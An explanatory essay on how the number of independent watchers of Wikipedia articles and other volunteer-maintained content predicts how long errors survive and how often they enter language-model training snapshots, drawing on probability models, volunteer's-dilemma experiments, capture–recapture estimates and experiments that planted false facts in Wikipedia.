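# How the number of independent watchers on a topic predicts the trustworthiness of training data

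## What a watcher is and how an uncorrected error reaches a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text called the training corpus. Volunteers wrote a good part of this text, including encyclopedia articles, computer code and answers to strangers' questions. Volunteers also correct it, but unevenly, with hundreds of people watching some pages and nobody watching others. If the number of watchers predicts where the errors are, a developer could judge how far to rely on a text before checking its facts.

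Two articles on the English Wikipedia serve as a comparison here. The one on Donald Trump had been edited about 50,700 times by January 2026 (*Wikipedia turns 25*, 2026) and usually gets just under 45,000 views a day (Seets, Lieb and Smith, *Wikipedia at 25*, 2026). The other is about John Bullock Clark, a Missouri politician who sat in the Confederate Congress during the American Civil War.

Suppose someone puts a false date into the Trump article and an editor restores the true one ten minutes later. A real error of this kind in Clark's article lasted almost 13 years. Around the end of 2012, in a change labelled as formatting, an editor entered 10 May 1865 as the end of Clark's term in the Confederate House of Representatives, although the same article gave the true date, 18 March 1865, elsewhere. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) describes the error and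 how Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, corrected it after asking ChatGPT to look for errors.

Now suppose someone copies the whole site once a month. Each copy, called a snapshot, keeps any error present when it was made, even after the site changes. The ten-minute error has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of being in a copy. Clark's false date was in every copy for almost 13 years, roughly 150 in a row. It must have been in the snapshot of 1 November 2024, which *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) used to study contradictions.

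### How text gets from a page into a model

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, regularly publishes complete copies of it that anyone can download. Seets and colleagues put the English edition at more than 5 billion words in about 7 million articles. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that developers train on these copies instead of the live site, so text that editors revert after a copy is made stays in the training data.

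The rest of the web takes more work to collect. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and save what they find. Common Crawl, another nonprofit, publishes the results of its crawls, and many developers start from its files. They strip out menus, drop duplicates and remove text that looks like spam or gibberish. This filtering depends only on a text's form, so a fluent sentence with a wrong year in it passes. Crawlers also pick up other sites' copies of Wikipedia articles, which may keep an error long after Wikipedia's editors have removed it. In training, the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next word of the collected text. The text doesn't show how many people, if any, had checked each page.

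The claim that the number of watchers predicts the quality of training data therefore depends on three premises: errors last longer on pages with fewer watchers, errors that last longer are more common in a snapshot, and a model trained on the snapshot repeats them.

Any of these can fail while the other two hold. Watchers may look and see nothing wrong. By 2025 Clark's article held the highest rating that Wikipedia's editors award, which involves a review for accuracy and is held by only 0.1 percent of articles. The article still gave the false date when it appeared on the site's main page.

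The number of errors in a snapshot depends on how often new errors arrive as well as how long they last. An article that receives 100 false edits a year, each lasting an hour, is wrong for about four days of the year, the same as an article that receives one false edit and keeps it for four days. If famous subjects attract enough vandals, the many brief errors in their articles could add up to as much time as a few long-lasting errors elsewhere.

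A model may still give the right date when its corpus contains a wrong one, because other documents outweigh the error, or it may have retained no date for Clark at all. An error can also reach an answer without being in the training data. Some systems fetch text when a question is asked, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and Semnani and colleagues name Wikipedia as a key resource for it. An error on the fetched page can then pass directly into the answer until the system fetches a corrected version.

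### Watchers, readers and followers

A watcher is a person or program that looks at a piece of content and could notice and correct an error in it. Most readers are not watchers, because they cannot or will not correct what they read. Seets and colleagues calculate that people have viewed Wikipedia's pages, in all languages, about 508 million times a day over the past decade. Only about 600,000 account holders make an edit in a given month. Contributors are not necessarily watchers either, since someone who adds a paragraph about a battle and leaves may not have checked the paragraph above it. A follower, who has put a page on a list or bookmarked a code project, may never come back to it.

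Programs that look for errors are also watchers. Approved bots made nearly 40 percent of Wikipedia's edits in 2024, though much of their work is updating statistics and repairing links. Some bots fight vandalism, but a bot that recognises insults can't detect that a term of office is listed as ending in the wrong month.

Software developers have argued for decades over the difference between being able to check code and actually checking it. In 2006 a post on Microsoft's security blog disputed the claim that open-source programs are safer because anyone may read their code. The post argued that the ability to inspect code does not confirm that anybody inspects it. Microsoft was selling closed-source rivals to those programs, but the objection is sound.

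*The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) gave the open-source argument its slogan, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond, a programmer, first presented the essay on 21 May 1997 at the Linux Kongress, a developers' conference. He named the saying Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Raymond's longer, more guarded version, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, is that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will soon pin down almost every problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. Torvalds insisted that these need not be the same person, and he thought finding a problem was harder than fixing it.

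Researchers have since tested the saying on real code, with mixed results. Raymond expected it to hold because each tester brings somewhat different tools and habits to the program, so a bug that is deep for one may be shallow for another. Extra people add little if they all have the same tools and habits.

Watchers need to be independent, meaning that their chances of missing a given error are not linked by shared sources, tools or beliefs, or by common control. For example, the F-91W, a digital watch, went on sale in 1989, according to Casio's *F-91W watches*. Suppose a newspaper once printed 1991, an encyclopedia article copied the year, and a hundred editors check the article against that newspaper. All hundred will approve the error, so they are no more useful against it than one editor. A collector with an old Casio catalogue would be more likely to catch it than all of them. Bayer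 found a likely case of this problem in the article on the actor Chris Pratt. According to the article, *People* magazine had ranked Pratt second among the sexiest men of 2014. The magazine seems to have assigned no such rank, but the HuffPost piece that the editors had cited supported the claim.

Oversight density is the number of independent watchers per unit of content, such as an article, a source file or a square kilometre of map. Even a rough upper estimate for Wikipedia is low. According to Wikipedia's statistics, the English edition had 7,184,429 articles in May 2026, and about 37,000 users had made more than five edits in the previous month. That is an average of one such user for about every 190 articles, though they don't divide the work evenly. Oversight density is related to attention, which is how much people view, search for or discuss a topic, but a page can have a lot of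 one and little of the other.

### How researchers count watchers

Nobody can count independent watchers directly, so researchers use stand-ins. The closest is the number of Wikipedia users who have a page on their watchlist, a personal list where registered users can follow the latest changes to any pages they choose. Wikipedia publishes this number only for pages with at least 30 such users. Below that, ordinary users see no figure, but administrators see the true one, at least on the English edition, according to the request *Display low numbers of page watchers to admins in XTools* (Sdkb, 2025). In the discussion under that request, a volunteer traced the threshold to a long-defunct tool, whose makers apparently settled on 30 in conversation.

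The secrecy is defensible, since a public list of unwatched pages would help vandals. Wikipedia keeps such a list, but only administrators can see it. A user named mk45654, who asked Wikimedia's developers for something better, complained that the list was seldom updated and described vandalism as a much larger problem on pages with few or no watchers. That was one user's impression, not a measurement. Measurements are hard to get partly because the threshold makes a page with no watchers look the same as a page with 29 in the public data, and the claim most needs testing in this range.

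Many watchers have also stopped editing, so Wikipedia publishes a second figure, the number of watchers who have visited recent edits to the page. "Recent" meant the last 180 days until May 2023, when Wikimedia's developers cut it to 30, a change documented in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Decrease wgWatchersMaxAge to 30 days, and display this on `action=info`* (2023). The shorter window lowers the count even if the same number of people are watching, so figures from before and after that month aren't directly comparable. One commenter on the change noted that many English pages have 30 or more watchers, of whom fewer than ten are active editors. Neither figure covers bots or volunteers who patrol the site-wide feed of recent changes, and the second can include people who opened an edit without checking it.

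Distinct editors are easier to count, because every page has a public history. But the history leaves out people who looked and found nothing to change, and it includes vandals and people who left ten years ago. The raw number of edits is a worse guide. Lists that need constant updating dominate the top of the ranking by edits. *Wikipedia turns 25* ranks the list of personnel at WWE, the wrestling company, first with 59,200 edits. Legalism, a school of Chinese philosophy, is sixth with 39,500, but the total does not show whether many people or one devoted person made them.

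Page views measure attention, and only 16 articles are on both the most-viewed and the most-edited lists in *Wikipedia turns 25*. Views are also very unequal. In a sample of articles from 2021, *In search of the least viewed article on Wikipedia* reports a median of just under 1,000 views a year and an average of around 13,000, so the typical article gets fewer than three views a day.

On rarely read pages, automated visits can outnumber human ones. *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)* describes this problem in older data, which combined the two. If crawlers visit every page three times a day, they add 90 views a month even to a page that hardly anyone reads. Wikipedia now counts automated views separately and recorded more than 88 billion in 2025. Seets and colleagues note that human views fell by roughly 8 percent from the year before, which the Wikimedia Foundation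 attributes to generative AI and AI search summaries. People who read only a summary elsewhere don't see the page, so they can't correct its errors.

For software, researchers can count the reviewers who approved or commented on a change, but this count doesn't measure how closely they read it and omits anyone who studied the code later. Stars, the public bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects, measure popularity, and a person can star a project without opening a file. Where users rate each other's notes or answers, the number of raters is often available, but a rater may give an opinion without looking anything up.

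### Errors that nobody has found

Survival time is how long an error stays in place before someone corrects it. The correction rate is the chance, per unit of time, that someone corrects an error still in place; statisticians call it the hazard. If editors fix a tenth of the remaining errors every month, the correction rate is 10 percent a month, and half the errors are gone in under seven months.

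Both are hard to measure on real errors, because researchers can time only the errors that somebody has found. Bayer's experiment shows what this can leave out. For a month from 5 October 2025, Bayer asked ChatGPT 5 to find at least one error in each day's featured article and checked its answers against the sources. Bayer judged that 28 of the 31 articles contained a valid error. One error was a week old and apparently arose when an editor misread "foul" as "four" in an account of a snooker final. A wrong floor count for the New York skyscraper 70 Pine Street, apparently a vandal's work, had lasted more than five years, and a misleading phrase about the actress Angela Lansbury dated from 2008. A study of correction times that ended in September 2025 would have included none of these. Its average survival time would have been too short, because long-lasting errors are the most likely to be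 missing.

The bias is probably worst on pages with few watchers. Fewer of their errors are found, so these pages seem more accurate than they are, and the gap between them and busy pages seems smaller than it is. A simple count of corrections could even make the best-tended pages appear to have the most errors. When an error is still present at the end of a study, statisticians can record that it lasted at least that long, instead of leaving it out. This partly corrects the bias, but it works only for errors that someone has found.

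Searching a frozen copy of Wikipedia comes closer to measuring uncorrected errors, because it can find errors that no editor has noticed. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 single facts at random from their frozen copy. Their program flagged 44 as possible contradictions of something elsewhere in Wikipedia, and the researchers confirmed 23 by hand. That is 3.3 percent, plus or minus 1.7 points at 99 percent confidence. Over half of a separate set of 331 contradictions, from articles that editors rank as vital, concerned numbers, and 42 percent of those numbers were off by one, often in a date or a year.

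The 3.3 percent is a minimum for the contradiction rate, since the program misses some contradictions, but it is not an error rate. When two statements conflict, the sampled one may be true, and the program cannot find a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts. Only someone who plants the errors knows about all of them, including those that are never found.

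## What probability theory predicts as watchers are added

In the simplest model, n people each read a page once, and the page contains one error. Each reader has a chance p of noticing and correcting it. If the readers are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is (1−p)^n. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the arithmetic for inspectors who each find 70 percent of faults. Together, two would find 91 percent and three would find 97.3 percent.

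If each watcher independently has a 30 percent chance of catching any given error, one watcher leaves 70 percent of errors in place, two leave 49 percent and ten leave 2.8 percent. People who open an encyclopedia for reasons other than checking it probably notice far fewer errors. If each has only a 1 percent chance, it takes 299 watchers to catch 95 percent of errors.

Real watchers come back to a page, and new errors keep arriving, so a better model includes time. Let each watcher have a correction rate λ. The combined rate of n watchers is nλ, and an error survives for 1/(nλ) on average. Let errors arrive in a correct claim at a rate μ. The claim then stays right for 1/μ on average, becomes wrong, stays wrong for 1/(nλ), and starts again. Dividing the wrong period by the whole cycle gives the long-run share of time for which the claim is wrong:

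μ / (μ + nλ)

Suppose a claim goes wrong after ten years on average (μ = 0.1 a year), and each watcher alone would take two years on average to correct it (λ = 0.5 a year). With one watcher, the claim is right for an average of ten years and then wrong for an average of two, so it is wrong a sixth of the time.

| Watchers | Average survival time | Share of time wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 17% |
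| 10 | 10 weeks | 2% |
| 100 | 1 week | 0.2% |

These rates are invented, so only the overall pattern matters. The last column is also the chance that a snapshot taken at a random moment contains the error, so in this model, the data gets worse the longer errors survive.

Going from one watcher to 30 cuts the share of claims that are wrong from 17 percent to 0.7 percent, and adding more watchers can lower it by at most another 0.7 percentage points. Nearly all of the predicted change therefore falls in the range where Wikipedia hides its watcher counts. Errors on a page with no watchers are never corrected, so after ten years a claim on such a page has a 63 percent chance of being wrong.

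### Invisible and difficult errors

In the model, every watcher has some chance of noticing every error. Suppose instead that a share s of errors is invisible to all of them, perhaps because they all rely on a source that contains the same mistake. The share of errors that survives n readings becomes s + (1−s)(1−p)^n. With s at 5 percent and p at 30 percent, ten watchers leave 7.7 percent of errors instead of 2.8 percent, and a thousand would still leave 5 percent.

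A test of AI models found a floor at about this level. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Each model was wrong on roughly 28 to 36 percent of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 pairs, but they were all wrong on 51. People may reasonably disagree about some of those pairs, but such disagreement explained only a small part of the panel's poor accuracy.

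Invisible errors also build up over time. If 5 percent of the errors in the earlier example are invisible, each claim picks up one about every 200 years, so a 20-year-old claim has nearly a 10 percent chance of containing one, however many people watch it. Only a watcher with different sources or methods can remove it. This may be why Bayer could find so many errors by running ChatGPT over articles that had already passed a human review.

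A less extreme possibility is that some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and each watcher notices 55 percent of the easy ones and 5 percent of the hard ones. Each watcher still notices 30 percent of errors on average. But ten watchers together now miss 30 percent of errors, about ten times as many as when all errors are equally hard to notice, and almost all the missed errors are hard ones.

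These watchers are independent in that one person's miss of a given error has no effect on another's. Their misses still coincide because they all struggle with the same errors. An error that the first watcher missed is probably a hard one, so the second watcher's chance of noticing it drops from 30 to 21 percent. Engineers met this problem in backup software, where programs that separate teams wrote without contact could still be expected to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues extended the idea to the search for faults in a single program in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*.

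More hopefully, their work also shows that deliberately different methods can do better than independence predicts. Suppose one watcher is good with dates and poor with names, and another is the reverse. Each notices 55 percent of the kind of error they are good with and 5 percent of the other kind. Together they miss 43 percent of errors, while two independent watchers who each notice 30 percent of all errors miss 49 percent. A bot and a historian might therefore make a better pair than two historians.

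If some errors are harder to find than others, older errors should also be corrected at a lower rate. Suppose a single watcher corrects easy errors at a rate of 2 a year and hard ones at 0.05 a year, and that the two kinds start out equally common. The average correction rate is about 1 a year at first, 0.3 among errors that have lasted a year, and 0.09 among those that have lasted two years. The average falls because most of the easy errors have been corrected, not because any error has become harder to find.

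Hoaxes on Wikipedia do show a falling correction rate. But the rate would also fall if all errors were equally hard to spot and watchers mostly checked new edits, as the volunteers who patrol recent changes do. An error they missed would then remain until somebody reread the old text. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need errors of known difficulty or a record of what people reread.

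### Leaving the work to others

We have assumed so far that each watcher works equally hard however many others there are. Economists study the alternative with a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group receives a benefit b if at least one person acts, and each person who acts pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. Everyone would therefore prefer someone else to act.

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) sets out the standard prediction, in which each person acts at random with a probability that leaves everyone indifferent between acting and waiting. People are indifferent when the cost of acting, c, equals the benefit, b, multiplied by the chance that nobody else acts, so each person in a group of n acts with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody acts is then (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs half the benefit, that chance is 35 percent in a group of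 three, 48 percent in a group of 15 and just under 50 percent in a group of 100. Adding watchers would make an error slightly more likely to go uncorrected.

In experiments, large groups do better than the theory predicts. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of 5, 31 percent of people in groups of three volunteered, compared with 20 to 23 percent in groups of 15, 39 and about 100. A third of the groups of three had no volunteer, while every group of 15 or more had at least one, although there were only a few large groups. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, yet groups with no volunteer became rarer.

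The experiment closest to editing an encyclopedia found no effect of group size. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate user comments, partly for hate speech. After a first batch, each worker could volunteer to rate another 30 comments, and one volunteer was enough to earn the whole team a bonus. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter in a further experiment, where the researchers made clear that the extra ratings had no use beyond the bonus. Wikipedia's editors presumably think their work has a purpose, so they may be more like the workers in the first experiment.

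In all these experiments, people were told that there was a job to do. A watcher has to look for problems, and may look less carefully if others have already looked. Cymek tested this with images containing rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and about 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither slacked. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent significantly less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

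The gain from a second watcher can disappear. Cymek cites an earlier experiment with a simulated chemical plant, in which two people together checked about as many of an automated system's decisions as one person did alone. Wikipedia resembles the condition with visible marks, since anyone can see who last edited a page, and a watcher who recognises a careful editor's name may not read the edit.

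Slacking makes λ in the formula fall as n rises. If each watcher's effort is proportional to 1/√n, a hundred watchers do the work of ten at full effort, and the claim is wrong 2 percent of the time instead of 0.2 percent. If effort is proportional to 1/n, adding watchers doesn't make the claim any more likely to be right.

### Attention also brings errors

Famous pages attract false edits as well as watchers, so μ may rise with n rather than stay fixed, as assumed so far. Some evidence suggests that new hoaxes on Wikipedia tend to follow a rise in attention to their subject. If μ grows in proportion to n, the number of watchers cancels out of the formula. With the earlier rates, the fraction of time the claim is wrong is 0.1n/(0.1n + 0.5n), or one sixth for any n. With one watcher, the claim is right for ten years and then wrong for two, on average. With a hundred watchers, it is right for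 about five weeks and then wrong for about one.

The two pages would still harm a training corpus differently. The quiet page would have the same error in every snapshot for two years. The busy page's errors would change or disappear between snapshots, so a developer could spot many of them by comparing several.

Proportional growth is an assumption. If false edits increase more slowly than corrections, busy pages are still more accurate, though by less than the simple model predicts. If false edits increase faster, the most-watched pages are the least accurate.

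### Effective numbers of watchers

Statisticians have a standard way to discount people whose errors are correlated. The average of n independent ratings has a variance n times smaller than that of a single rating. If every pair of ratings has a correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than this by a factor of 1 + (n−1)ρ. The n ratings are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones. This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many raters join. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited supply of similar models would be worth 2.6.

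Watchers with different owners aren't necessarily independent either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from three companies were right 92 percent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten verdicts from five weaker models, each prompted in two ways, were equivalent to about 3.5.

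This effective number can't replace n in (1−p)^n, because the formula for the effective number is about averages. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) describes it as a result about averaging standardised errors, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict even the accuracy of a majority vote. In an encyclopedia, one person who notices an error can correct it even if everybody else misses it, so the relevant probability is that all the watchers miss it, which the correlation between pairs does not determine.

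For example, suppose ten watchers each notice 30 percent of errors, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two. By the formula, they are equivalent to 3.6 independent watchers, who would miss 28 percent of errors. But the same average and correlation can produce different results. If everyone notices 8 percent of errors and each watcher independently notices 24 percent of the rest, the ten together miss only 6 percent. If nobody can see 32 percent of errors and each watcher independently notices 44 percent of the rest, they miss 32 percent. The effective number is useful where a site combines people's ratings, but for corrections one needs to know how many errors nobody can see.

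### Estimating what two reviewers missed

The overlap between the errors two people find can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) recounts how the mathematician George Pólya applied the idea to proofreading in 1975.

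Suppose Ann finds 20 errors in a text, Ben finds 15, and 10 of the errors were found by both. Ben found 10 of Ann's 20, so he seems to find about half of all errors. His 15 would then be about half the total, so the text has about 30 errors. Ann and Ben have found 25 different errors between them, so about five remain. In general, if two people find a and b errors and share c, the total is about ab/c.

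The estimate depends on Ann and Ben finding errors independently. If the text has 30 errors, and they both check it against the same book and find 14 of the same errors, the formula gives a total of 21.4. They have found 21 between them, so the text looks almost clean even though nine errors remain. If they had divided the text between them and found only five of the same errors, they would have found all 30, and the formula would give a total of 60.

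The first kind of mistake is more worrying here because it makes text look cleaner than it is, and it does happen in practice. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the doctors who code diagnoses for France's hospital database often report the same cases to other registers. A patient in one source is then more likely to be in the other, so the estimated number of cases is too low. According to the same review, testing two sources for dependence requires a third.

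Hard errors cause the same bias even when the reviewers never communicate, as Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that prepares old books for the web, warns in *Confidence in Page Algorithm*. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) measured the bias in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* by simulating inspections of documents that each contained 30 defects. When both inspectors were skilled and all defects were easy to find, the basic formula typically gave a total 3 percent too low. When two-thirds of the defects were hard to find, the total was 57 percent too low, or 13 defects. The inspectors would have found about 12 of them, so they would have expected one more defect when 18 remained.

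A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each count before dividing, then subtracts one from the result. It gives an answer even when the reviewers share no findings, but in the hard case its estimate was still 53 percent too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger still recommend it for deciding whether to inspect a document again, since a rough estimate is often enough for that. For an encyclopedia, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum. Errors that neither reviewer could notice never appear in the counts, so no version of the formula can include them.

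El-Emam and Laitenberger also cite a controlled experiment with real inspectors, in which teams of two found significantly more defects than one person, but teams of four did little better than teams of two. If each inspector independently found 30 percent of defects, two should find 51 percent and four should find 76 percent. The teams of four may have gained so little because their members missed the same defects or made less effort.

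### A simulated map

In 2023 researchers published a simulation of Linus's law on OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers draw. It is an agent-based model, in which simulated people follow simple rules. The map was a grid of 400 squares, each standing for a feature, such as a road, whose mapped position was off by up to 40 metres. Between 1 and 33 simulated mappers moved around the grid for 100 steps, preferring nearby squares with large errors. Each mapper had a randomly assigned skill level, and an edit replaced the old position only if the new one was more accurate.

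The average error fell steeply with the first few mappers and then levelled off, partly because mappers were less likely to notice the smaller errors that remained. The rules also guarantee some levelling off, because each square keeps its best attempt so far, and a tenth attempt is less likely than a second to beat all the earlier ones. Keeping the best attempt also meant that error fell when the mappers' skills varied more, even if their average skill stayed the same. This supports Raymond's view that a mixed group finds more than a uniform one.

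The researchers chose the simulation's settings to fit measurements of real English roads, and the resulting curve followed those measurements closely. This shows that simple rules can produce the pattern, but a fitted match is weak evidence that mappers follow those rules. The curve also did not reproduce the wide variation between real places with equal numbers of mappers. And because no simulated edit could make the map worse, the simulation cannot show what happens when attention attracts false edits.

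### What the data could show

The models disagree about things that researchers can measure.

| If this is true | The data should show this |
|---|---|
| Watchers are independent and errors are equally hard | Doubling the watchers halves the average survival time, and old errors have the same correction rate as new ones |
| Some errors are invisible to everyone | The share of errors that survives stops falling at some number of watchers, and a new source or tool finds errors even on the best-watched pages |
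| Errors differ in difficulty | The correction rate falls with age, even where watchers reread old text as often as new |
| Watchers leave the work to others | Each watcher corrects fewer errors of equal difficulty as the group grows |
| False edits grow in proportion to watchers | Survival time falls as watchers increase, but the share of wrong claims in a snapshot does not |

Several of these could be true at once, and some would mask the effects of others. Correction times alone cannot show whether busy pages are more accurate; that requires counting the errors on busy and quiet pages at the same moment. Even equal counts would not refute Linus's law, because the busy pages may have received a hundred times as many errors. Planting the same number of errors that are equally hard to find on each kind of page removes that difficulty.

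## Experiments that planted errors in Wikipedia or removed a watcher

Since 2004, several people have planted errors in the English Wikipedia to see how long they would last. In one experiment, editors removed every error within three hours; in another, about half remained after two months. These results are relevant to the first premise, that errors last longer where fewer people watch, but none of the experimenters compared articles by number of watchers.

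### Thirteen errors from one account

In the summer of 2004, the *Post-Standard* of Syracuse, New York, published an article dismissing Wikipedia as an authority. The blog Techdirt suggested inserting something false and seeing how long it lasted. Alexander Halavais, who taught at the State University of New York at Buffalo, put errors in 13 articles and planned to wait about two weeks before fixing them. In his announcement, which CommerceNet reproduces, he predicted that most of the errors would remain. Editors removed all 13 within hours, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia proves its amazing self-healing powers* (2004), and within three hours at most, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

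Some of the errors were plausible. One was that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years, and another was that Disney's *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. A third was a scandal involving cocaine and prostitutes, added to an obscure article on a short-lived political party in New Brunswick, Canada.

But Halavais made the changes under one name, "Dr. al-Halawi", and Wikipedia shows anyone the full list of an account's edits. An editor who doubted the Oscar could open that list and undo the other 12 changes without knowing anything about Douglass. Because the 13 errors were linked in this way, they provide little more evidence of how often editors notice a false fact than a single error would. The editors who caught them were checking the site-wide feed of recent changes, so the number of people watching each article may have made no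 difference. *A reader writes internet research ethics org appoints a Wikipedia vandal*, a reader's letter in Silicon Valley Watcher, argues that the errors might have lasted much longer if Halavais had masked the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

Frozen North took up the same challenge and got the opposite result. *Wikipedia != Authoritative?* reports that Frozen North inserted five errors over five days, and all of them lasted until Frozen North removed them. A commenter objected that the errors had been up for only 20 hours to five days, in articles that hardly anyone would have read in that time. The commenter wrote that it was easy to get away with a false statement about Empúries, an ancient town in Catalonia, but that editors would quickly correct one about George Bush. Neither experiment could test whether articles with more watchers are corrected faster.

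### Fictitious facts about philosophers

In November and December 2007, P.D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, ran a more careful test to measure how often Wikipedia editors quickly correct small, inaccurate changes. Magnus inserted invented facts about philosophers, which the paper calls fibs, in ways meant to make it hard to trace one fib to the next (Magnus 2008, *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*).

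*Fibs in the Wikipedia*, the raw data published by Magnus, lists 36 fibs in 35 articles. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 (42 percent), marked three as needing a citation, and left 18 alone. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson 2008) gives a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, but only for the fibs that somebody caught. A "citation needed" mark leaves the false sentence on the page, where a snapshot will pick it up, so 21 of the 36 fibs (58 percent) were probably still there after two days.

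Even with the precautions, one detection often led to others. One person removed the fib that Carl Hempel whittled at departmental colloquia, then those about Montaigne and Aquinas, in the order Magnus had entered them. A second person removed three in a row from the articles on George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green. A third removed two fibs about John Stuart Mill and one about Kierkegaard. These three people made nine of the 15 removals, so at most nine people made all 15.

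The editors who removed the false claims did not need to know any philosophy. The one who corrected Hempel's article had a user page saying they mostly did vandal patrol and minor edits. The one who deleted a claim about Foucault's art therapy, three minutes after it appeared, sent an automated warning about adding content without a reliable source. Another deleted the claim that colleagues had called Heidegger "Edmund II", saying it gave undue weight to something trivial, an objection that would apply equally if the claim were true. These editors judged the form of an edit, so a false statement that followed Wikipedia's conventions more closely might have passed.

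Editors missed many of the planted errors, including the claims that Bertrand Russell published a volume of poems under the name Christian Bellows and that Kant's friends circulated handwritten copies of his verse. They took almost eight hours to remove a story that Hegel ran naked through a house while chanting the Lord's Prayer in Latin. They also missed the outlandish claim that J.M.E. McTaggart's antique collection included the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose.

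None of the fibs cited a source. A false claim that cites a nonexistent book might be even more likely to survive, because few editors look up references. The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's community newspaper, described taking citations at face value as standard practice and warned that elaborate falsifications could meet the site's quality standards.

### Why the first few hours matter

In Magnus's data, editors removed or marked 16 fibs in the first nine hours, but only two of the remaining 20 in the next 39 hours. The hourly correction rate was therefore more than 20 times lower after the ninth hour.

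Either explanation from the previous section would fit. The easy fibs may have been caught first, or the patrollers may have moved on to newer edits. The article on David Hume favours the second explanation in at least one case. Magnus had written that Hume wrestled with local sportsmen in Bristol until a shoulder injury stopped him. Nobody objected for almost 52 hours. Then a vandal replaced a few sentences of the article with sexually explicit nonsense. An editor undid this at once and, two minutes later, marked the wrestling claim as needing a citation. The claim was no easier to doubt than before, but an editor was now looking at the page.

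Magnus later repeated the study and reported "surprisingly similar results" in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023). The share of fibs removed within 48 hours had apparently changed little, even though both the site and its community had changed. In a blog post about the new paper, *It took me years to write it* (Magnus, 2023), Magnus relays computer scientist Jim Hendler's point that Wikipedia had altered its culture and practices to address at least some of the early worries about it. Those changes don't seem to have made much difference to how often editors removed uncited, fluent falsehoods within two days.

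### Errors left for months

Gregory Kohs, a former editor and a critic of Wikipedia, waited much longer. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, quotes Kohs's own report that 63 percent of the errors in 30 articles persisted for weeks or months. IOL's *Hoax lasts 9 years 9 months 3 days*, a Washington Post story, reports that half the errors in 31 articles remained undiscovered after more than two months. The percentages measure different things, since an error that somebody removed after five weeks counts towards the first but not the second.

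If the slower correction rate in Magnus's data had continued, only about 2 percent of the fibs left after nine hours would have lasted another two months. Kohs's result suggests that the rate keeps falling. The comparison is rough, because the slower rate comes from two corrections and the two experimenters planted different kinds of error. Still, it shows that extrapolating a 48-hour result at a constant rate would be misleading.

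Some of Kohs's errors were on widely read pages. One was that the pain of inflammation comes from rhyolite, a volcanic rock, released by the human body. Another was that Ecuadorian students in three-piece suits led hikes in the Galápagos Islands, and a third was that testers of an early paper-bag machine had lost two thumbs and a toe. By Kohs's count, readers had viewed the articles with these errors more than 125,000 times without anyone correcting them. At a rate of one correction per 40,000 views, there should have been about three. Kohs picked these examples because they had survived, so the typical correction rate is probably higher, but they do show that reading a page is very different from watching it for errors.

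The watchers' knowledge may have mattered more than their number. An error about an obscure canal in New York was corrected, while errors about Ecuadorian customs, Indian legends and Japanese history lasted. IOL connects this difference with an editing community made up largely of young, white, Western men. Four examples can't establish the pattern, and the inflammation error doesn't fit it.

The end of the experiment also showed that a watcher can make Wikipedia less accurate. Kohs had repaired eight of the articles when an administrator blocked the account. Another editor then began putting the falsehoods back, on the principle that editors should reverse a blocked user's edits on sight, whatever their content.

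### Links that nobody missed

In 2012 Gwern Branwen, a writer and Wikipedia editor, deleted 100 external links (links to other websites at the end of an article) from randomly chosen pages without logging in. Before analysing the outcome, Branwen asked other editors on a mailing list to predict how many links had been restored, and almost none had been.

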